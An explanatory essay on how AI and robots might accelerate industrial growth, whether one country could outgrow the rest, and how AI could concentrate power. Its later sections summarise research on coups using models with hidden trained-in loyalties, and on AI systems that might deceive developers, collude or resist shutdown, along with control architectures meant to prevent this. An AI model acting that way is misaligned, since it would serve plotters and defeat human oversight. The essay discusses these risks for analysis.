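Epoch AI's *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) starts with the factories and parts that robot makers have now. It estimates that companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots, 570,000 robotic arms and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, with vacuum cleaners making up most of the wheeled robots. Production has doubled about every three years, averaged over the main types of robot. Humanoid production has doubled every six months, but from almost nothing, and buyers mostly want the machines for research or publicity.

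Demand for robots would soar if they could do most manual work. To see what might happen then, Denain and Rivière looked at tanks and fighter planes in the Second World War and at drones after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth multiple rose by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. A similar shock would shorten the doubling time for established types of robot to 10 to 16 months, fairly close to Binder's figures.

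Robot makers would first need factories. Building one takes 6 to 9 months in China if everything goes well, and two years or more in most Western countries. But converting an American car plant can take as little as 6 to 10 months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas.

They would also need precision reducers, the gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a knee or an elbow. Denain and Rivière count six planetary reducers in a typical humanoid, and the world makes about 3 million of these a year. Even if robot makers bought every one, they could build only 500,000 humanoids a year. Cycloidal reducers, another type, set the same limit, because each robot needs four and the world makes 2 million a year. More dexterous hands would need many more gears.

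This cap is temporary. Reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Chinese suppliers are already expanding. Denain and Rivière think that if demand jumped at the end of 2027, the industry could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, or 5 to 10 million if suppliers expanded aggressively. Ten million robots working day and night could do the work of more than 40 million people, assuming they were as capable as people and never broke down.

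Binder's tables can miss a shortage of one type of gear, such as reducers, because his method treats machinery as a few broad industries. He calculates that a $30,000 robot replacing a worker who costs $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks. But nobody can buy the robot if there are no gears for it, and the wages that robots save will probably fall once robots are common.

Over the first few years, though, the two estimates are close. Binder's model passes 20 million robots in about the fourth year. Denain and Rivière deliberately leave out robots that build robots and AI that manages the expansion. Both would have to work for an industrial explosion to happen, so their estimate is of little use for predicting what would follow those first few years.

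### Energy, materials, chips and permits

In the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder identifies energy as the hardest physical constraint. Building the factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. If the economy switched to electricity, its fastest doubling time would rise from 10–11 months to about 17 months with nuclear power or 18 with solar panels and batteries, before allowing for delays or consumption. The solar figure is probably too low, because it includes only four hours of battery storage. Binder agreed with a reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff* who objected that this wasn't nearly enough for a reliable supply.

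Metals seem to matter less. Mines would have to use poorer ores, and Binder estimates that copper and nickel producers might need two or three times as much equipment for the same output. But mining is such a small part of the economy that this would barely change the growth rate. Gold and silver could be harder to replace in electronics, and the industry would have to learn to use less of them.

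Chips are more contentious. Binder assumes that a computer needs about a quadrillion operations a second to match a human brain. On that assumption, a single server replaces over a hundred workers, and chips make up a tiny share of the economy's capital. But the plausible range for the estimate he relies on spans four orders of magnitude. At the top of that range, a hundred times his central figure, a $425,000 server would replace little more than one worker, and at $30 an hour, the saved wages would take over five years to cover its price. Binder tests only a tenfold increase in the computing requirement, which lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years. He acknowledges that a thousandfold increase could be a strong drag, but expects the drag to be temporary because the cost of running models keeps falling.

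A reader on LessWrong thought that chip factories might hold up growth even at the lower costs, because they are complex and take a long time to build. Binder replied that the economy could compensate for the delay by expanding chip production earlier, but said he hadn't examined the industry in detail. The other loop needs chips too, so AI researchers who need them for experiments would be bidding against companies that need them to run robots.

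These estimates hardly account for permits. Binder's fastest scenario assumes no regulatory delay. He also leaves out the backlogs for turbines and transformers, because they reflect how long the queue is, not how long the equipment takes to build. Leaving them out makes sense for estimating how fast an economy could grow in principle, but a company that wants to connect a factory to the grid next year still has to wait in the queue.

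Local opposition is slowing the construction of data centres. At least 20 American projects were cancelled after pushback from residents in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth over three years, according to figures that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Binder expects builders to move to whichever state or country lets them build. A robot factory can go almost anywhere, but its power line is harder to move because it has to cross the land between the power station and the factory.

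### Atomically precise manufacturing

Drexler's most ambitious claim about production concerns atomically precise manufacturing, and it is much older than his work on AI. Atomically precise manufacturing means building things by guiding molecules into place, so that each atom ends up where the design puts it. His book *Nanosystems* (1992) describes tiny machines that press reactive molecules together at chosen points to form chemical bonds, and other machines that join the resulting parts into larger ones. Such a factory could make very different products from the same cheap raw materials with far less retooling, and it could also make its own gears.

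Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order a gene specifies. In 1981, Drexler proposed protein design as a first step towards more general molecular machines, and AI has made that step much easier. But a ribosome makes only chains of amino acids and works in water, so it can't make a steel beam or a solar panel.

The Nobel Prize-winning chemist Richard Smalley thought the larger plan was impossible. He argued that mechanical fingers would be too fat to work in such a small space and too sticky to release the atoms they held. Drexler answered that his designs had no such fingers and relied on positioning reactive molecules, much as enzymes and ribosomes do. In their published exchange in 2003, Smalley replied that enzymes need water, which rules out many materials engineers would want to make.

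*A Matter of Size*, the US National Academies' 2006 review of the government's nanotechnology programme, found that nobody could reliably predict how fast atomically precise manufacturing systems would run, how often they would make mistakes or how efficiently they would use energy. The committee did not call the technology impossible, and it recommended funding researchers who could back up their models with experiments. No one has since publicly demonstrated a machine that can make a wide range of products this way.

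The error rate alone could decide whether the idea is practical. Suppose a machine misplaces one molecule in a million, and a single mistake ruins the part. About 37% of parts with a million molecules would come out perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with ten million. Designers could add spare components or have machines check each step, as cells do when they copy DNA, but both use space and energy. AI could help chemists search for more reliable reactions, but the chemists would still have to measure the error rates in a laboratory.

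## When a lead in AI becomes a lead in economic power

Whichever country first gets these feedback loops going will have a head start. Britain had one in the Industrial Revolution and lost much of it within about a century, as the United States and Germany learned to build and improve the same kinds of machines. An AI leader might lose its head start in the same way, or use it to get so far ahead that no other country could catch up.

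### Outgrowing the rest of the world

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson makes the case for a lasting lead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a decisive strategic advantage. Davidson asks whether a country could get one just by growing its economy, without attacking anyone or breaking any international rule.

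Ordinary growth doesn't allow this. If two countries both grow by 3% a year, the one that is twice as large stays twice as large. Davidson expects growth to become superexponential once AI and robots can do all the work, and then the larger economy grows faster. He illustrates this with a formula:

*Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)*

*Y₀* is output at the start, *t* is time, and *k* sets how strongly output feeds back into growth. The amount added each year is proportional to output squared, so a country with twice the output adds four times as much. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 2 and the rest of the world with 1. The table uses *kt* as its measure of time.

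| *kt* | Leader's output | Rest of the world | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 0.45 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 0.495 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

Under ordinary exponential growth, the leader's share would stay at 67%. Here, the rest of the world nearly doubles its output by the last row, but by then it produces only a small share of the total.

The formula gives the leader infinite output at *kt* = 0.5, so a real economy would have to depart from it before then. Davidson also makes the argument without infinite output. A country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at 3% growth. If both follow the same path, it stays 14 years ahead. But if output eventually doubles every two years, those 14 years amount to seven doublings, and the leader's economy is 128 times as large. Doubling every two years is slower than Binder thinks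 fully automated factories could grow, though Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth very much.

### Trade and copying

The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the countries that produce the rest trade freely with one another, they grow as one large economy and, under the same formula, the United States falls behind. Davidson therefore thinks that a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

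Davidson suggests two ways to reach half of world output. The first is for the United States to increase its own share, as Britain did between 1500 and 1900, when its share rose eightfold from 1% to 8%. A similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. This is a weak precedent, since Britain's rise took four centuries and never brought it close to half. The second is an alliance. On Davidson's figures, the United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together have about 50.5%.

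With such a narrow majority, the bloc's share of world output would rise slowly under the formula. By the time it reached 90%, the rest of the world's economy would have grown about 45-fold, whereas in the two-to-one example it would have grown by only 78%. That would give the others plenty of time to copy the bloc's technology or win over one of its members. If the European Union left, the bloc would lose its majority.

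Cutting off trade would also be expensive, because no country makes everything it needs. Semiconductor production, for example, depends on essential steps carried out in many countries. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts every country's output to a third. An economy that doubled every year would recover in about 19 months, so a government intent on dominance might accept the loss. It might also avoid most of the loss by decoupling gradually.

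Davidson takes copying more seriously. A follower can often learn from the leader's finished product instead of making the same discoveries itself. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it published a graph of how performance rose with the computing used to answer a question, and Davidson thinks the graph alone made similar models much easier to reproduce. Foreign engineers can also take a robot apart to learn how it works. Another problem for the leader is that its own companies would want to sell abroad, because AI is most valuable in combination with workers and factories, and most of those are in other countries. An American model might teach a German company to build robots, which would then build more robots in Germany.

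Open-weight models make copying easier still. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones. The economic value of such a lag depends on how fast the economy is growing. If two countries follow the same path and output doubles every *T* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's economy

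*2^(L / T)*

times as large. At 3% annual growth, four months is worth about 1%. If output doubles every year, it is worth 26%, and if output doubles every month, the leader is 16 times as large.

A follower's economy may lag by more than its models do, since it also needs chips to run them and firms that know how to use them. The four-month figure compares only models that outsiders can test. According to *AI's Economic Winners*, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, Anthropic initially gave a preview of its Mythos model only to a group of organisations working on cyber defence. If developers keep their best models to themselves for longer, the real lag could grow without changing the published estimate.

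Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. Its government would have to block profitable sales and make its citizens poorer in the short run. He thinks the most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power might also try.

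Some readers of his argument think it would be much easier. They point out that people copy products at human speed. If a leader with superhuman AI makes progress 100 times faster than normal, a six-month lead equals 50 years of ordinary progress, and a new machine that takes a German engineer a year to understand will be long obsolete by then. Leaks should also become rarer when AI systems do the secret work and few people know the details. One commenter thought that under these conditions even a small country could outgrow the rest.

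Davidson replied that the German engineer would have AI too, either bought from the leader or only somewhat worse than the leader's, so copying would speed up along with invention. He also expected companies with scarce knowledge to bargain for a large share of the profits. For example, ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines for printing the most advanced chips, could wait six months and deal with the leader's rival. The disagreement is mainly about whether followers get comparable AI before the leader has built most of the new factories. With a four-month lag and factories that double yearly, followers probably would. The commenters assume either a longer lag or factories that double much faster.

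Even a very large lead might not be permanent. Once the leader reaches the limits of what technology can do, its growth slows and the others catch up. Davidson thinks the leader could prevent this by claiming resources in space while it is still ahead. Far more energy is available there than on Earth, which receives less than a billionth of the sun's output. He leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output could take much more than 60% of the resources in space. He also sets aside military responses, though a rival that expected to become irrelevant would have reason to consider them.

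### Which feedbacks make a lead last

How much copying it takes to close a gap depends on what is widening it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models this with a leading bloc of countries and a following one. He tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in the hardware they have to run it on. If there is plenty of hardware, the model comes down to two equations:

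*yearly change in x = βz − ax*

*yearly change in z = ρx − bz*

Here *x* is the gap in quality and *z* the gap in use, both on a logarithmic scale, so that a constant gap means a constant ratio. The quality gap shrinks at rate *a* as the follower copies the leader's technology, and the gap in use shrinks at rate *b* as the follower adopts it. But wider use gives developers data and experience, which improves their AI (*β*), and better AI persuades more people to use it (*ρ*). If *a* and *b* are both positive, the lead grows when

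*βρ > ab*

Suppose a leader is equally far ahead of its rivals in AI and in economic power. Copying alone would close a fifth of each gap every year, but each gap also adds 30% of its own size to the other. Both gaps then widen by 10% a year. If each adds only 10%, both shrink by 10% a year. So a lead can last even if rivals copy the technology and AI never learns to improve itself.

If better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can copy it, *a* becomes negative and the lead always grows. A shortage of chips at first limits how widely the leader can use its AI, but it ends up protecting the lead if the leader spends its extra income on chips and data centres that the follower can't afford. Slow investment in other kinds of capital mostly affects how long these changes take.

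Sytsma calls a self-reinforcing lead of this kind a decisive economic advantage. He ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values, giving the leader a head start of three months to two years. In about 21%, the conditions favoured convergence. In another 28%, the lead was self-reinforcing but grew slowly, and after 20 years the leader's income was on average only 1.3 times the follower's. In the remaining 51%, the leader's income was at least 100 times the follower's after 20 years, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster throughout.

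As Sytsma makes clear, these percentages are not probabilities. They depend heavily on the values he allowed. He let the quality gap's effect on itself range evenly from −0.30 to 0.50 a year, so five eighths of his simulated worlds had AI that reinforced its own lead, and in his equations all of those worlds diverge. Those worlds produced 96% of the hundredfold leads. Of the other 82 hundredfold leads, 80 came from reinvestment in hardware and two from wider use alone. In his model, then, a lead can last without self-improving AI, but it rarely becomes enormous. Cunningham and colleagues found that the feedback loop in AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, although they measured something slightly different.

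Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that catching up never gets easier as the gap widens. If it did get easier, as it did for Japan and China in the twentieth century, the lead would level off at a large but finite size. He leaves out alliances and trade in goods, so the model doesn't cover the German robot factory.

He then tests what the follower could do once the leader's income is five times its own. One package of measures restricts the leader's access to computing power and supply chains and makes it harder to build more hardware. At medium strength, this package prevents 67.5% of the hundredfold leads that arise without self-reinforcing AI, but only 6.2% of those that arise with it. Limiting the leader's sales in other countries prevents 14.5% and 0.6% of them, respectively.

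Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this for self-reinforcing AI, where even strong measures soon stop working. In the other cases, the strength of the measures matters a great deal. With the same fivefold gap, the weakest version of the first package prevents 30% of hundredfold leads and the strongest prevents 93%. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may struggle to impose such restrictions, unless it controls something the leader can't easily get elsewhere.

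### Why spreading AI may matter more than inventing it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who studies how general-purpose technologies such as electricity spread, thinks people pay too much attention to who invents a technology first. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an April 2025 interview with Asia Experts Forum, he argues that the leaders of past industrial revolutions were the countries that put new technologies to use across their whole economies, not necessarily those that monopolised the newest inventions.

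One of Ding's cases is the late nineteenth century. Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States trained large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine tools and standardised parts across industries. He argues that this is a large part of why the United States became the leading economy.

A country that copies a technology could gain more from it than the country that invented it, if it uses the technology more widely. Suppose one country invents a technology that doubles productivity, but uses it in only a tenth of its economy. Its output rises by 10%. A second country copies the technology badly and raises productivity by only 40%, but uses it in half of its economy, so its output rises by 20%.

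Ding has long thought that this favours the United States. According to CSIS's *U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, he finds the country better placed to spread AI because more of its training institutions meet a basic standard of quality. He recommends training more AI engineers and helping smaller firms adopt AI, and he prefers "running fast" to restricting China's access to technology. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (December 2024), he still described China as a fast follower in AI.

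Ding's advice conflicts with Davidson's strategy for dominance, which depends on restricting access. The technologies Ding studied also took decades to spread, which gave followers time to train engineers. Davidson considers a much faster change, in which the leader may have built most of the world's factories before a follower can train the engineers it needs.

Ding's theory also assumes that trained people are scarce. If AI can do much of the work of fitting new technology into a business, as Drexler expects, a country might need far fewer engineers but more chips and electricity. So far, the slow progress from code to finished software supports Ding. But his evidence comes from a few industrial revolutions, and the technologies of those periods could not help with their own installation.

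Today, too, the countries that invent a technology don't necessarily use it most. CFR cites a Microsoft report that ranks countries by the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the highest, and the United States came 24th. The ranking counts anyone who used AI at all, so it may not reflect how much each country's companies gain from it.

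China's government seems to agree with Ding about what matters. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology rather than aim for artificial general intelligence, and that they support everything from chips to applications. If Ding is right, China has chosen a good strategy, though its training institutions may not be able to carry it out.

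### Where the United States and China stand

The two countries lead in different things. The figures below on investment, researchers, website visits and electricity come from CFR, those on computing from Epoch AI, and those on robots from the International Federation of Robotics. Some of the figures are a year or two old.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in a sample of AI supercomputers, 2025 | About 75% | About 15% |
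| Private investment in AI, 2024 | Over $109 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Employers of the world's top AI researchers, 2026 | 32% | 37% |
| Visits to AI model websites, August 2025 | 93% | About 6% |
| World manufacturing output | About a sixth | Over a quarter |
| Industrial robots installed, 2024 | About 34,000 | About 295,000 |
| Electricity generation (United States = 1) | 1 | 2 |

The investment figures exaggerate the American lead because they leave out government spending. CFR puts Chinese state spending on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology at about $900 billion over ten years, though nobody knows how much of that went to AI or how well officials spent it. Chinese organisations also receive nearly 70% of the world's AI patents, but the number of patents is a poor measure of their value.

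Website visits miss some use of Chinese models, because many are open-weight and a company in Brazil, for example, can run one on its own servers without ever visiting a Chinese website. Users can also switch quickly. After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, China's share of visits rose by 10 percentage points to 13% in two months, then fell back to about 6%.

American companies are better placed to speed up AI research, which needs chips and money. CFR considers leading-edge chips China's biggest shortage and thinks it has slowed the country's training of frontier models. But China has more manufacturers, robots and electricity, so it is better placed to build factories that build more factories. Denain and Rivière estimate that it can build a robot factory much faster than most Western countries can. An American lead in AI could therefore turn into a Chinese lead in production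 if the best models spread quickly and physical construction is the slow part.

The United States and China depend on each other. China wants Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia relies heavily on Chinese minerals to make them. Both governments have used export controls to exploit this dependence. The United States also relies on Taiwan, where TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. TSMC is investing $165 billion in Arizona, but CFR reports that the American share of leading-edge chip manufacturing will probably reach only about 28% by 2032. Until then, a sudden break in trade would deprive the United States of much of the computing power behind its lead.

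### The White House's "Great Divergence"

Historians use "Great Divergence" for the period when industrialising countries pulled away from the rest of the world. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) examines whether AI will cause a second one. The council works for the US president and openly favours the US. It credits Donald Trump's administration with laying the groundwork for American dominance in AI and quotes his promise that America will win the race. According to Nextgov's *Trump policies are helping ensure the US leads in global AI revolution* (2026), the main purpose of the council's paper is to document the growing gap between rich countries that can afford to invest in AI and developing countries that may fall behind.

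The most useful part of the council's analysis is a collection of forecasts. Most studies of how much AI will add to output look about ten years ahead, and their estimates range from around 1% to 45%. The council leaves out artificial general intelligence, although it cites a 2001 estimate by the economist Robin Hanson that growth could reach 45% a *year* if machines did all human work. Davidson and Sytsma expect a lasting divergence in that situation.

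Without it, even the largest forecast gain wouldn't produce one near Davidson's scale. If AI added 45% to American output over ten years and nothing to anyone else's, and all countries otherwise grew at the same rate, the American share of world output would rise from 25% to about 33%. With a gain of 7%, a mid-range forecast, it would rise to about 26%. Other countries would benefit from AI too, so the real changes would probably be smaller.

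The Council of Economic Advisers also gives one piece of evidence too much weight. It calculates that AI-related investment raised GDP at an annualised rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025, and says this seems to rule out the lowest forecasts. But those forecasts concern the gains after about ten years, whereas spending on a data centre counts towards GDP during construction, whether or not the data centre ever makes anyone more productive. The council concedes in a footnote that its 1.3% comes before any productivity gains.

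The claims about America's partners are weaker still. The Council of Economic Advisers reports that the economies of members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by an average of 2.5% a year between late 2022 and the third quarter of 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7 group of rich democracies. It finds this unsurprising, given the members' "forward-looking view of AI and technology". But the partnership began in December 2025, after that period, and the United States and Japan belong to both groups.

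## Who controls the capacity inside a country

Suppose the head of the water company learns that its new lamps fail early and decides to install them anyway. Today, carrying out that decision takes many people. An engineer has to sign the test report, a buyer has to order the lamps, and installers in ten countries have to fit them. Any of them can refuse, demand more money or call a newspaper. A government that wants to do something its staff think is wrong depends on them in the same way, from the clerks who process the orders to the police who carry them out.

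If each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of refusing or leaking, the chance that nobody does is

*(1 − p)^n*

If a plan needs 200 people and each has a 2% chance of disrupting it, it goes ahead undisturbed less than 2% of the time. If it needs only ten, it goes ahead undisturbed 82% of the time. Real people don't decide independently, since leaders pick loyal staff and one refusal can encourage others. But a leader who needs ten people instead of 200 still faces a much lower risk of disruption.

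If AI does the work of those 190 people, using 190 copies of a model doesn't restore the lost chances for someone to refuse, because the copies share the same training and will tend to refuse or comply together. Whether they refuse then depends heavily on how the developer trained that one model and who can change its instructions.

Past technologies have changed how many people a ruler needs. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) gives an example from research by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot warriors could fight with it, and that elite held power. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and as massed infantry replaced the chariot elite, power spread and economic inequality fell. Rulers have also needed workers and taxpayers. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that states built schools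 and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers.

### Three ways people could lose control

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) describes how a very small group could seize a country, even an established democracy. A head of government could replace officials and soldiers with AI systems loyal only to that leader. Someone at an AI developer could train a hidden loyalty into a model that passes its security tests and that the government then uses. Or a few people with sole access to the best models could use them for planning, persuasion and hacking until they are strong enough to take over. Nobody has yet tried any of this, so the argument rests on past coups, in which plotters needed many accomplices.

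Drago and Laine think ordinary people could lose their influence without anyone plotting to take it. They argue that governments and companies look after people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power, and that AI would weaken both reasons. They compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on oil or minerals rather than on taxing their citizens' work. A government with an oil field doesn't need good schools to pay its bills. Drago and Laine answer the common objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that this gives the government no reason to pay for the school.

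Some oil states have treated their people much better than others, though. Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Between 1995 and 2014, both countries had slightly over $8,000 of resource income per person, and each had been under a single autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that this would help people in an autocracy with advanced AI, because surveillance and cheap autonomous drones could make revolt hopeless.

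Norway did better than either, but it was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. The comparison suggests that a country's institutions when wealth arrives matter at least as much as the source of the wealth. Drago and Laine accept that good government can break the curse, but they worry that few countries are as well governed as Norway and that there isn't much time to improve the others.

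Kulveit and colleagues describe gradual disempowerment, in which even the people at the top may lose control. People now influence institutions deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Institutions also serve people simply because they can't run without them. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of output, and about 60% of output goes to labour. If AI can make decisions faster and better than managers, companies that insist on human managers will lose business to those that don't. Governments face similar pressure from rivals.

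At first, crime could fall, public services could improve and people could get richer, even as they lose influence over what the economy produces. But a state that taxes AI profits would have less need for productive citizens, and a police force of machines would follow an order to break up a protest. Laws that AI drafts and interprets could become too complicated for citizens to follow without its help. In the worst case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, and many people could no longer afford necessities. All of this could happen with each AI system doing exactly what its user asked.

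| Account | How people lose control | Who ends up with it |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enabled coup | A small group plots to take power | The plotters |
| Intelligence curse | Governments and companies no longer need workers, so they stop investing in them | The owners of AI and the states that tax them |
| Gradual disempowerment | Institutions hand over one decision after another to keep up with competitors | Possibly no human at all |

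A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Giving many organisations access to the strongest models would make a coup harder, but it would also create more competitors, each under pressure to remove people from its decisions. Taxing AI companies heavily could keep former workers out of poverty, but the government would then depend on those companies for revenue, much as a rentier state depends on oil.

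### What might keep power spread out

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), the philosopher Petr Jedlička argues that people will resist more than the gradual scenarios suggest. He objects that every feedback loop in those scenarios makes matters worse and none slows them down. He expects people to form opinions about advanced AI, organise and come into conflict over it before it arrives. He calls this upheaval a social singularity, and thinks the most serious disruptions could come from it as well as from the technology. The local opposition that has stopped some American data centres fits his description well.

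Jedlička argues from social theory and historical analogies and does not estimate how strong the opposition would be. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to spend some of their AI profits on influencing politics and public opinion, which would weaken the opposition. Timing probably matters most, because a strike is a serious threat only while the employer still needs the strikers, before AI has replaced them.

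Competition between developers would also help. Drago and Laine expect AI companies to collect a kind of rent from the whole economy, but the companies could do so only if their customers had no other supplier. If several companies sell similar models, prices should fall towards the cost of running them. It would also be hard for the head of one company to become the only person with a powerful model. Open-weight models, which are only a few months behind the best closed ones, add to this protection because a developer can't withdraw them once they are released.

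Downloadable models don't come with the chips needed to run them, however. Suppose a campaign group can rent 100 chips and a ministry owns 100,000. Both can download the same model, but the ministry can run a thousand times as many copies. Workers replaced by AI also have no labor left to withhold, even if AI is cheap and widely available.

Ownership would at least give that worker an income. If output tripled while labour's share fell from 60% to 20%, total wages would stay the same and the whole increase would go to the owners of capital. A public fund could hold some of that capital on everyone's behalf, as Norway's does with its oil money. That fund is worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. If it paid out 3% a year, each person would get about $9,000, enough to supplement a Norwegian wage but not to replace it.

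Kulveit and colleagues see a political drawback to redistribution. A government has to keep its citizens reasonably content while it depends on their taxes. If they come to depend on its payments instead, they have to worry about displeasing it. Shares in people's own names would be harder to take away than benefits, though the owners would still need courts willing to protect their property. Drago and Laine add that a country that taxes AI to pay everyone a basic income could fall behind countries that don't.

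Legislators could also require a human decision in courts and policing, or restrict what AI systems may own. Kulveit and colleagues consider such limits mostly stopgaps, because the more money a rule costs companies, the more reason they have to get around it. Child labour bans, which have lasted for generations in rich countries, are only weak evidence against this view. Some employers would profit from child labour, but the bans also suited economies that needed educated adults, and nobody knows how well they would have lasted otherwise.

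To guard against coups, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power, that auditors search models for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. These measures would have to replace some of the protection that reluctant officials and leakers provide now. Leaks happen in human organisations without anyone planning for them, but in an automated organisation someone has to decide that the systems will keep records, that a court or parliament can read them, and that this body has enough AI of its own to interpret them.

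Other proposals would give ordinary people AI of their own. Kulveit and colleagues suggest AI delegates that argue for a person's interests where events move too fast for the person to follow. A delegate is useful only if it represents its owner faithfully. Drago and Laine want developers to build AI that makes workers more productive and, later, AI that answers directly to individual users. They also want better defences against AI catastrophes, partly because fear of a catastrophe gives governments a reason to centralise control.

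### Where money and jobs have gone so far

A few companies already receive much of the money. In August 2026 Reuters, citing one source, put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion at the end of July. Axios, relying on unnamed sources, put OpenAI's at nearly $70 billion in late September. If both figures are right, each company has a rival with similar revenue.

Spending on data centres is probably a better guide to who will hold the capacity, because it determines who can run the most copies of an AI system. After first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned combined capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to the Financial Times. Amazon and Alphabet later raised their plans. These companies rent much of their computing power to others, so they don't decide what every chip does, but they can choose their customers.

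Employers still need people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found no economy-wide job losses in American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month up to June 2026. Employment at the firms in the sample had risen by about 6% since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by about 4% even in the 20% of occupations most exposed to AI.

Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers in the exposed occupations therefore had about 19% fewer jobs than if their employment had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

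Most of the gap came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. The losses occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Employment was flat or rising in occupations where AI mostly complements workers. Drago and Laine had predicted in April 2025 that companies would first stop recruiting beginners and then cut jobs at progressively higher levels. The first part of that prediction looks right, but beginners tend to suffer first in any hiring slowdown, so it is weak evidence about whether managers will be next.

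Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they control for education, some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a weaker pattern. Fortune (2026) reports that Google economists blamed interest rates for the original finding. That explanation has become less convincing, since the gap has kept widening long after rates peaked. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years among young people without degrees as well as among graduates, although graduates are much more likely to work in exposed occupations. A generally weak job market would explain that, but AI could still be making it worse for some of them. Other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford,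 but interest rates also rose in both countries that year.

NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) describes more encouraging results from a comparison of more than 21,000 American firms by the financial company Ramp and the workforce research company Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12% in the two years after they adopted it. The economist Anders Humlum told NPR that the heavy users "are hiring more than anyone else".

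Both findings could be correct. Firms that are already growing may buy more AI and hire more people, or firms with AI may take business from competitors, which then recruit fewer beginners. Neither study measures whether workers have lost bargaining power. But employers have so far kept their experienced staff, who are usually best placed to notice wrongdoing and refuse to take part.

### Whether the AI will obey anyone

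Staging a coup with AI and using it for good government both require AI that follows orders. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler argues that people can control even superintelligent systems by organising them much as they organise large projects today, in what he calls an agency architecture. Several models compete to propose plans and criticise one another's proposals. People choose a plan, with AI advisers pointing out problems and trade-offs. Specialised systems then carry out bounded tasks, while others monitor the results so that people can revise the plan.

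At the water company, one system might be allowed to order lamps for up to $50,000 but not to touch the test reports, and a different model would check the deliveries. Drexler argues that a system whose only job is to finish an order on time and within budget has no reason to seek power or resist being switched off, though he accepts that one with a persistent, unlimited goal might. To keep the components from conspiring, he would give them opposing roles and different training and restrict what they can tell one another, so that no single component has to be trustworthy. He concedes that models may still cheat on their objectives or deceive their developers, and that people may misuse them, but he regards these as problems for engineers and governments to solve.

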